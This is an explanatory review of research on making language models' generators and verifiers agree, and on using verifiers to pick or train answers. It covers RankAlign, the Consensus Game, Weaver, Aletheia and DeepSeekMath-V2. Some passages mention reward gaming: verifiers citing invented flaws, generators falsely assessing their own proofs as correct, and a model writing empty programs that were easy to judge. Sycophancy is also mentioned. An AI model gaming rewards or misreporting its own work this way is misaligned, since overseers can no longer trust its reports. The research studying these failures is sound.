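$$l_G = \log\frac{p(A)}{1 - p(A)}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

The generator's score *l_G* depends on the probability *p(A)* that the model starts its answer with the first word, or piece of a word, of candidate *A*. The verifier's score *l_V* compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether *A* is right. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores over many questions and answers, where 100 means a perfect correlation.

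Training works on two question-and-answer pairs at a time. Call them *w* and *l*, where the generator gives a clearly higher probability to the answer in *w*. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big)$$

The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly a difference affects the loss. Suppose *β* is 1 and the verifier says "Yes" with probability 0.3 to *w* and 0.6 to *l*, the reverse of the generator's order. The loss is −log(0.3/0.9), or about 1.10. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.41. RankAlign moves the verifier towards the generator's ranking, whether or not that ranking is right.

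Rodriguez and colleagues tested RankAlign on naming categories, finding synonyms, predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia questions. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on right answers, a version of consistency fine-tuning, and two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer one response to another. RankAlign beat them all and raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points. With Gemma on the category task, the correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2 with RankAlign, but was 73.0 with consistency fine-tuning.

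The team describes the loss of accuracy as mild. It was mild on the category task and small for the two Llama models' generators on the last-word and trivia tasks, but it was severe for Gemma on trivia. Gemma became more consistent, with the correlation rising from 19.4 to 56.8, but it got worse at both generating and judging. The share of right answers that began with one of the generator's 100 most likely words fell from 88.6% to 44.5%, and the share of right answers that the verifier accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%.

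The researchers also tried the reverse, moving the generator towards the verifier's ranking. This usually closed less of the gap, reaching a correlation of 87.1 on the category task. But on that task it raised Gemma's accuracy as a generator from 83.7% to 90.2%, while RankAlign left it unchanged. Which ranking should be adjusted depends on which is more reliable, and a method that uses no labels cannot check this directly.

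### Common answers and correct answers

Some of the disagreement that RankAlign measures is reasonable. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same condition, so a good verifier should accept both, but a good generator should say "heart attack" far more often because people do. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but few people asked for an example would think of oganesson. Training that forces the generator's and verifier's scores to match could therefore teach the model to reject correct answers because they are rare.

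A follow-up by some of the same researchers addresses this. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, imagine an agent that isn't sure which answers are right but behaves consistently. When someone asks for a right answer, it gives only answers it believes are right, and when someone asks for a wrong one, it gives only answers it believes are wrong. For any answer *y*, this means that

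$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y), \qquad p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\,b(y)$$

Here *p_V* is the agent's confidence that *y* is right. The agent gives *y* with probability *p_G* when asked for a right answer and *p_G′* when asked for a wrong one. The factor *a* is how often it picks *y* for a right answer when it believes *y* is right, and *b* is how often it picks *y* for a wrong answer when it believes *y* is wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

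$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

Both *a* and *b* are high for common expressions and low for rare ones. If they are roughly equal, they cancel, and the verifier's odds should match the ratio *p_G*/*p_G′*. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" with probability 0.6 when asked for a right answer and 0.006 when asked for a wrong one, and "myocardial infarction" with probabilities 0.02 and 0.0002. The probabilities for the two names differ by a factor of 30, but both ratios are 100, so a consistent verifier would accept each name with a probability of about 0.99. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* directly in a real model, so the assumption that they cancel remains untested.

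Correcting the score helped even before any training. On a set of instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders, Gemma-2-9b's raw generator score ranked a correct response above a wrong one 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler correction, which subtracts how likely the response is without any question, raised this to 81.0% and raised the correlation with the verifier from 16.3 to 44.0. Much of the apparent inconsistency on this task therefore came from how researchers measured it. On programming problems, the same correction lowered the correlation, although the version based on wrong answers raised it slightly.

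The team's training method, FLORA, moves the corrected generator score towards the verifier's ranking. It also trains on some labelled examples and drops pairs in which the verifier's preference contradicts a known label. On programming problems, it raised Gemma-4-31b's correlation from 22.4 to 76.3, compared with 40.9 for RankAlign's loss and 49.0 for consistency fine-tuning. Its verifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved. With Qwen-3.5-9B, however, plain fine-tuning on labelled answers separated right programs from wrong ones better than FLORA did, at 94.1% against 88.9%.

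These scores measure how well a model ranks a fixed set of responses, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not show that the answers the model itself puts first have improved. FLORA also needs some correct labels, so it loses part of the original appeal of consistency training.

### The Consensus Game

The two opinions can also be reconciled without changing the model. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, treat the problem as a game between a generator and a verifier, which they call a discriminator. A random draw first picks "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result. The generator chooses an answer from a fixed list. The verifier sees this answer and guesses what the draw was. If the guess is right, both players receive 1, and otherwise both receive 0. Their expected payoff is

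$$u = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y} \pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y)$$

where *v* is the result of the draw, *y* is an answer, *π_G* gives the generator's probability of choosing each answer and *π_D* gives the verifier's probability of each guess. The factor of one half is there because the two draws are equally likely.

The players do best when they share a code, whether or not it matches the truth. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the options are Honolulu and Nairobi. The generator could say "Nairobi" whenever the draw is "correct" and "Honolulu" whenever it is "incorrect", and the verifier could read the answers the same way. Both would win every time, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though it gets Obama's birthplace wrong.

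Jacob and colleagues rule out such codes by charging each player for moving away from its starting beliefs, which come from the language model. The generator's payoff becomes

$$u_G = -\lambda\, D_{KL}\big[\pi_G(\cdot \mid v),\, \pi_G^{(1)}(\cdot \mid v)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y} \pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y)$$

The starting probabilities are *π_G*⁽¹⁾. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far the current probabilities have moved from them, and *λ* sets the price of moving. The verifier pays a similar penalty. If the verifier stays fixed, the generator's best reply to a draw of "correct" is to multiply each starting probability by a bonus for the verifier's approval:

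$$\pi_G(y) \propto \pi_G^{(1)}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\pi_D(\text{correct} \mid y)}{2\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose the generator starts with 0.4 on Honolulu and 0.6 on Nairobi, the verifier calls them correct with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and *λ* is 0.1. Honolulu gets a weight of 0.4 × e⁴, or about 21.8, and Nairobi gets 0.6 × e^1.5, or about 2.7. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives Honolulu a probability of about 0.89. The generator now ranks Honolulu first because the verifier's preference for it was stronger than the generator's initial preference for Nairobi. With a much higher penalty, *λ* = 1, Honolulu would reach only 0.46 and Nairobi would still rank first.

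In the full method, called equilibrium ranking, both players adjust over 5,000 rounds, each responding to the average of the other's past choices. The system then ranks the answers by either player's final probabilities. With four options, each round took about 40 microseconds, so a question took roughly a fifth of a second.

The experiments used the 7B and 13B versions of LaMA, language models that Meta released in early 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), English reading exams (RACE-High), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), and a 200-question test of helpful, honest and harmless replies (HHH). The "Contrast" column compares how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a right one and when asked for a wrong one. The game's generator starts from these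 values.

| Benchmark | Model | Generator alone | Verifier alone | Contrast | Equilibrium ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 47.3 | 42.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13B | 51.9 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High | 7B | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High | 13B | 47.9 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| MMLU | 7B | 30.4 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 13B | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
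| HHH | 13B | 60.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 61.1 |

The 7B model attracted attention at the time by scoring 58.3% on ARC-Challenge, above the published scores of LLaMA-65B (56.0%) and Google's PaLM-540B (53.0%). But the contrast alone had raised its score to 56.5%, so the game added less than two points. On RACE-High the game added between three and four. The contrast is close to the correction that Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues later derived from their model of a consistent agent, so a good part of the benefit may have come from adjusting for common wording.

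The game was most useful when neither role was clearly better. On HHH, where the 13B model's verifier was much better than its generator, the generator lowered the result by eight points, although other penalty weights corrected this. On grade-school math problems, the game did about as well as a simple majority vote among 20 answers.

### When both opinions are wrong

In the Obama example, the verifier happened to favour the correct answer. If it had instead given 0.3 to Honolulu and 0.8 to Nairobi, the same formula would have raised the generator's probability for Nairobi from 0.6 to 0.95. The penalty keeps the generator and verifier close to the model's original probabilities, which helps only if at least one of them favoured the correct answer at the start. This is the main objection to every method that rewards agreement, and it also applies when researchers use agreement among many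 samples as a training label.

Li and colleagues accept that a model can be consistent while both its answer and its verdict are wrong, but they argue that agreement still works as a filter for training data. In arithmetic, 66% of all Alpaca-30B's answers were right, compared with 83% in the pairs where answer and verdict agreed. The share of correct verdicts rose from 72% to 91%. Fine-tuning on the filtered pairs therefore trains the model on better examples than it usually produces.

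A short calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, a verdict is right with probability *q*, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Among the answers that the verifier accepts, the share that are right is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

With *p* = 0.66 and *q* = 0.72, the formula gives 0.83, which matches the share Li and colleagues found. If both probabilities are 0.4, it gives 0.31, so filtering by agreement would leave worse data than before. If the verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator, the formula no longer holds, and the verifier's approval may not indicate whether an answer is right.

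Alpaca-7B comes close to the bad case. Only 39% of its arithmetic answers and 40% of its verdicts were right, and filtering raised the share of right answers by just three points. Li and colleagues suggest that such a model starts out too weak for its agreeing pairs to teach it much. Fine-tuning raised Alpaca's consistency from 50% to 86%, but its share of right answers fell slightly, to 37%. The model was trying to answer correctly on half of these questions. Even if all its inconsistent verdicts fell in that half, it would still have accepted about 73% of those answers, when only 37% were right. So on more than a third of the questions it tried to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer and then approved it. On trivia, its answer score fell from 63% to 50% while its consistency rose.

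When one role is much stronger than the other, the pairs that agree mostly reflect the stronger role, so the method may improve only the weaker one. Li and colleagues saw this on trivia and style rewriting, where the 30B model's verdicts improved but its answers were no better than with unfiltered training. Both roles can improve when they have different strengths, as in arithmetic.

In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) try to deal with false agreement inside the game. They call an outcome collusion when it doesn't depend on whether the generator was trying to be correct. In their Bayesian Decoding Game, they therefore look for a separating equilibrium, in which the generator behaves differently depending on whether it drew "correct" or "incorrect". This excludes a generator that always outputs "Nairobi", but not one that uses "Nairobi" as a code for correct and "Honolulu"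 for incorrect, because that generator also behaves differently for each draw.

The new game rewards the players only if they rank all the candidates in the same order. Zhang and colleagues prove that *n* candidates give *n*! equilibria, because any shared order earns the reward. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, and the reward doesn't favour the true one. They narrow the choice by penalising the largest difference between the two players' probabilities and by starting both players from the language model's own probabilities, much as Jacob and colleagues do. Each player reacts to the other's latest move instead of the average of all past moves, so the game settles faster. In one example it took about 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the Consensus Game.

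A further step looks for "specious" answers, which seem right to both players but are wrong. Each answer gets a combined score:

$$\text{Rel}(y) = \eta \cdot DA(y) + (1 - \eta) \cdot c(y)$$

Here *c* is the correctness score from the game, and *DA* is a separate measure of how clearly the answer fits the question. The system gradually increases *η*, the weight on clarity, until an answer that the players labelled correct ranks below one they labelled incorrect. It then marks the answers that changed places as specious. This may catch a muddled answer near the borderline, but it can't help choose between "Nairobi" and "Honolulu", which are equally clear. Zhang and colleagues say their approach can fix errors caused by inconsistency but not those caused by poor reasoning.

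Across four benchmarks and the same two LLaMA models, their game averaged 60.1% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for the Consensus Game and 50.6% for the generator alone. On RACE-High with the 13B model, it scored 60.3%, below the Consensus Game's 62.8%. The gains are modest, and the results don't directly measure whether the game prevents two wrong opinions from agreeing.

Consistency training still has strong advocates. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many familiar faults of language models are failures of self-consistency, including sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user's opinion. Developers normally train a model on one response at a time, so they may never penalise two responses that contradict each other. Pres and colleagues propose a general objective that does:

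$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})]$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters *θ*. The term *L* rewards ordinary good performance, measured against real data or outside rewards, and *φ* scores the consistency of a group of responses *y* to related prompts *x*. Generator-validator consistency is the case where the prompts are a question and a request to judge the answer.

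They keep *L* in the formula because *φ* alone has useless solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had built to study it. A model that already flatters its users can become more consistent by flattering them every time. To steer it away from flattery, *L* has to bring in information from outside the model, which the first consistency methods set out to avoid.

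## Choosing among answers with a separate verifier

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones is still useful if it produces right ones often enough and a separate verifier can find them. Training on judging and consistency training both try to make the generator a better judge, whereas adding a verifier improves the system's answers without changing the generator's judgement. Without the verifier, the generator will still make the same mistakes, unless developers also train it using the verifier's scores as a reward.

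Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI established the approach that later work followed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 school mathematics problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A generator with 6 billion parameters, used with a verifier, slightly beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Pairing a small verifier with a large generator worked much better than the reverse.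 Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers relied on coarse cues and did not check the solutions thoroughly.

### Verdicts in words

A verifier of this kind, often called a reward model, takes a solution and outputs a number without writing out any working. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to give the verdict in words instead. They gave the model a solution, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability that the next word was "Yes" as the score, much as in RankAlign.

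A one-word verdict leaves no more room for checking than a number does, and this version did only about as well as the numerical scorers or slightly better. The larger gain came when the verifier wrote a step-by-step check before its verdict. Any single check may contain a mistake of its own, so the system draws several and averages the results:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

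Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the solution and *v_i* is the *i*-th written check. The experiments usually used 32 checks.

In one problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. A wrong solution took $10 as the price of the pair, so it calculated a discounted price of $8 instead of $16. The numerical scorer gave it 0.999 out of 1. The written checks calculated the correct price and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. They were less decisive on a harder problem about the equation of a line, where they gave a wrong solution an average of 0.438, compared with 0.827 from the numerical scorer.

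For the mathematics tasks, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used as training examples. The researchers showed it a reference solution with the right answer alongside each solution it checked, and they kept only the checks that reached the correct verdict. They then trained Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model, to write such checks without seeing a reference solution.

Gemini 1.0 Pro alone solved 73% of the school problems in Cobbe and colleagues' dataset. When the trained verifier chose among its solutions, the figure rose to 93.4%. On MATH500, which is much harder, it rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on school problems. Much of that improvement would come from any trained verifier, as the results on mathematics questions from MMLU show:

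| Questions | One answer | Numerical scorer | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Written checks improved on the numerical scorer's results by 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder material. On MATH500, five solutions with written checks matched the numerical scorer's result with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. But checking each of the five solutions 32 times takes 160 written checks, compared with 32 quick scores, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce computation.

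Another comparison supports using a separate verifier more directly. Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Pro judge the solutions, which it had written itself, with the same number of checks. The less capable Gemma model chose better. Gemini had supplied both the solutions and the practice checks for Gemma's training, so Gemma's advantage came from that training and the correct labels used in it.

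### Combining many weak verifiers

Developers who lack labelled solutions can still use verifiers that other people have trained. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built a system called Weaver from 33 such verifiers, a mix of reward models and ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. The verifiers varied widely in quality, and a simple average gives the worst as much influence as the best. Weights fitted on a full set of labels beat the simple average by up to 11.2 points, but fitting them on only 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by an average of 20.1%.

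Weaver gets round this by estimating each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose verifiers A, B and C make unrelated errors, and each is equally reliable on right and wrong answers. If A is correct with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree when both are correct or both are mistaken:

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%, the three equations have only one solution in which every verifier does better than chance. In that solution, A is correct 90% of the time, B 80% and C 65%. Finding these accuracies requires no labelled answers. Weaver solves a more general version, in which a verifier may be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. It first turns every score into a yes or no and drops the verifiers that seem uninformative. It uses the 1% of labels only for overall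 figures such as the share of answers that are right.

The system then combines the votes:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid s_1, \dots, s_m) \propto \Pr(\text{right}) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(s_i \mid \text{right})$$

where *s_i* is the vote of verifier *i*. Suppose half of all answers are right, and A accepts an answer that B and C reject. A simple majority would reject it. The formula gives it a 55% chance of being right, because A's record outweighs the other two together.

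Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows Pass@100, the ceiling for any method of selection.

| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
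| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

A simple average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer. Weaver scored 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in early 2025. The "gap" in the paper's title is the difference between the system's score and Pass@100, not the gain that Song and colleagues measure. The gap was 19.7 points with majority voting and 4.2 with Weaver.

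The results on science questions may not carry over to other settings. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the Weaver team's released scores to choose among answers from an older Llama model. Taking the answer with the highest combined score reached 86% to 93% on MATH500 but only about 43% on a larger set of GPQA questions, where a single verdict from one randomly chosen judge gave 46% to 49%. The original test used a different generator and different questions, so the two results don't contradict each other, but users can't assume Weaver will help on a new task without trying it.

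The assumption that the verifiers' errors are unrelated is a likely weakness, because the method can rate verifiers as reliable when they make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding verifiers, which they attributed partly to shared errors on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of olympiad problems where very few of the answers were right.

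Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the team trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. The paper reports a 99.97% cut in computation for verification, but its totals for each question fall by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), presumably because the lower total includes the computation used to write the answers. The small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's data and tested on the rest, so it is specialized for one kind of question.

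### Why more answers stop helping

All these verifiers accept some wrong answers. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random has a 66% chance of being right. If the verifier accepted only 5% of the wrong answers, the chance would be 89%.

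The difficulty of the questions matters as much. Suppose only 5% of the answers are right, and the verifier again accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 4.5 right ones and 19 wrong ones, so only 19% of the answers it accepts are right.

Iyengar gives the exact chance that a system drawing *N* answers will submit a right one:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

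Here *a* is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the *N* answers, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted answers that are right. It doesn't depend on *N*, so drawing more answers cannot raise the system's accuracy above it. The table applies the formula to the three cases.

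| Answers drawn | 30% right, 20% false positives | 30% right, 5% false positives | 5% right, 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 61.1% | 74.2% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 86.2% | 17.8% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 88.5% | 19.1% |

In the last case, a set of 100 answers includes at least one correct answer 99% of the time, but the system submits a correct answer only 19% of the time.

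The system picks at random among the accepted answers and submits nothing if there are none. The formula assumes that every answer to a question has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, and that the verifier's error rates are the same for all of them. But real questions vary widely in difficulty. In one set of 128 problems, Llama-3-8B solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a right answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

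Verifiers also tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. When Iyengar took the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one, the success rate on MATH500 changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, majority voting raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points. Averaging many verdicts, as generative verifiers do, therefore helps with occasional errors but not with errors that most of the verdicts share.

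Most of the systems in this section choose the highest-scoring answer rather than a random accepted one. Their maximum accuracy depends on how often the top-scoring answers are right, which can be more or less often than the average for accepted answers. If a few wrong answers earn top scores, a larger pool is more likely to contain one, so accuracy can fall as the pool grows. That would explain the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions.

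False positives can also do harm, since a program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a more thorough set to find the programs that had passed wrongly. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. Even when they ignored the compute used by extra attempts, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts. A system that stops at the first accepted program finishes the easy problems early, so its later attempts go to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. In the first case above, if the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the value of a right one, each accepted answer has an average value of 0.66 − 2 × 0.34, or −0.02, which is slightly worse than submitting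 nothing.

### Aletheia

Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind, applied a verifier to problems that had no answer key. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that looks for flaws and a reviser that repairs them. All three work in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker cannot read. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the system outputs a solution once the verifier approves it. A solution that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier, while a critical flaw sends the problem back to the generator for a new attempt. If the system reaches its limit on attempts, it can report that it found no solution.

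All three roles run on the same underlying Gemini model. The team separated them because the model could spot flaws it had missed while writing if it judged the finished solution without the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long train of thought may act as misleading evidence for a wrong conclusion. If either is right, a model's judgement depends partly on what is in its context, so a separate check can help even when the same model does it. But that check will not catch errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

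On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 and scored 93%. Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, scored up to 90% without the separate roles. On doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues consider it useful that Aletheia sometimes gives up, because experts have little time to check proofs and many would accept fewer answers if those answers were more reliable.

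In the largest test, in December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and the other 12 were ambiguous.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
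| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier saved the mathematicians from reading nearly 500 more outputs, but most of the outputs it approved were wrong. When right answers are rare, even a verifier that rejects most wrong answers can approve more wrong answers than right ones. This one approved a flawed proof on about one problem in five. Nobody graded the outputs it rejected, so it is unknown how many of them were right.

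Nine of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature, leaving four problems that Aletheia had wholly or partly solved for the first time. The team had counted as many as nine such problems before it finished searching the literature, and it first published a figure of five. None of the four was worth a research paper by itself, although one led to a paper after people and AI generalised it. Checking the mathematics took the experts less time than finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

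Deep Think alone solved 8 of the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved, using twice as much computation. This comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that Deep Think may have solved and Aletheia missed.

A stronger Gemini model did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. The team ran Aletheia twice with different versions of the model, and each run returned answers to the same six problems. For each problem, most of the experts consulted accepted at least one answer, though two of the seven who assessed one problem disagreed. Of the 12 answers, 9 were correct. The verifier had also approved the other three, of which one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one was based on a misreading of the question. Human experts had to pick the better answer to each problem.

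A verifier built on the same model will have trouble noticing some of these errors. Aletheia tends to read an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer, and a verifier that reads it the same way will find nothing wrong. Web search greatly reduced references to papers that don't exist, but the system still cited real papers for results they don't contain. In one answer it credited a 1976 paper by the mathematician János Galambos with a "classical result" that does not appear there.

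## Using a trained verifier to teach the generator

Aletheia's generator learned nothing from the answers its verifier rejected. Some researchers instead use the verifier to train the generator. They expect the generator to produce work that meets the verifier's standards, and perhaps to apply those standards to its own work once the verifier is removed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a mathematics model on this idea in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the fault the model was meant to fix. A generator asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. Yet the generator could improve a proof once the verifier had pointed out the errors. The usual reward for correct final answers does little to fix this fault, because a model can reach the right number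 through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final number to check.

### From expert scores to a verifier

The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Its proofs were short and full of errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

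Shao and colleagues used these scores to train the verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any flaws and gives a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives half the maximum reward.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, show that models often reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. They asked a range of leading models to judge 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics, which experts had analysed. The average share of invalid proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons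 also held up against the experts' analysis.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model learned from those grades to judge whether each reported flaw was real and whether the flaws justified the score. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

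where *R_format* is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and *R_meta* is the second model's mark for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented flaws now earns nothing.

With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Some rise in quality was to be expected, because the second model also produced the quality figures, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that model rated highly.

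The second check also does not penalize missed flaws. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A verifier that overlooks a flaw therefore loses reward only through its score.

Kong and colleagues tested a similar reward separately, using a grader that could also penalise missed flaws because it compared each analysis with an expert's. They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter verifier and tested them on 94 held-out proofs. The version rewarded only for correct verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, while the one also rewarded for sound reasons rejected 72.1%. The second version also scored higher on a measure that balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, with 69.0 compared to 66.4. The test is small, but it suggests that checking the reasons can improve the verdicts too.

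### Paying the generator to assess itself accurately

At first, Shao and colleagues trained the generator only to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. To deal with the false claims of correctness, they then had it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, including a score. Their instructions for each problem tell the generator that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct, and include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

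For a response in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own score, and *m* is the meta-verification mark for the generator's self-assessment. The table gives the reward for each combination of *s* and *s′* when the self-assessment is otherwise sound (*m* = 1).

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
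|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 (half right) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A generator that scores its own proof accurately receives a reward of 0.24 if the proof is worthless, 0.62 if it is half right and 1 if it is correct. If it gives a perfect score to a flawed proof, the reward falls to 0 for a worthless proof and to at most 0.50 for a half-right one.

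The weights also give the model more reward for improving a proof than for admitting its flaws. A half-right proof with a wrong self-score earns at least twice as much as a worthless proof with an accurate self-score. This helps guard against the failure in *$V_1$*, where a model wrote empty programs because they were easy to judge.

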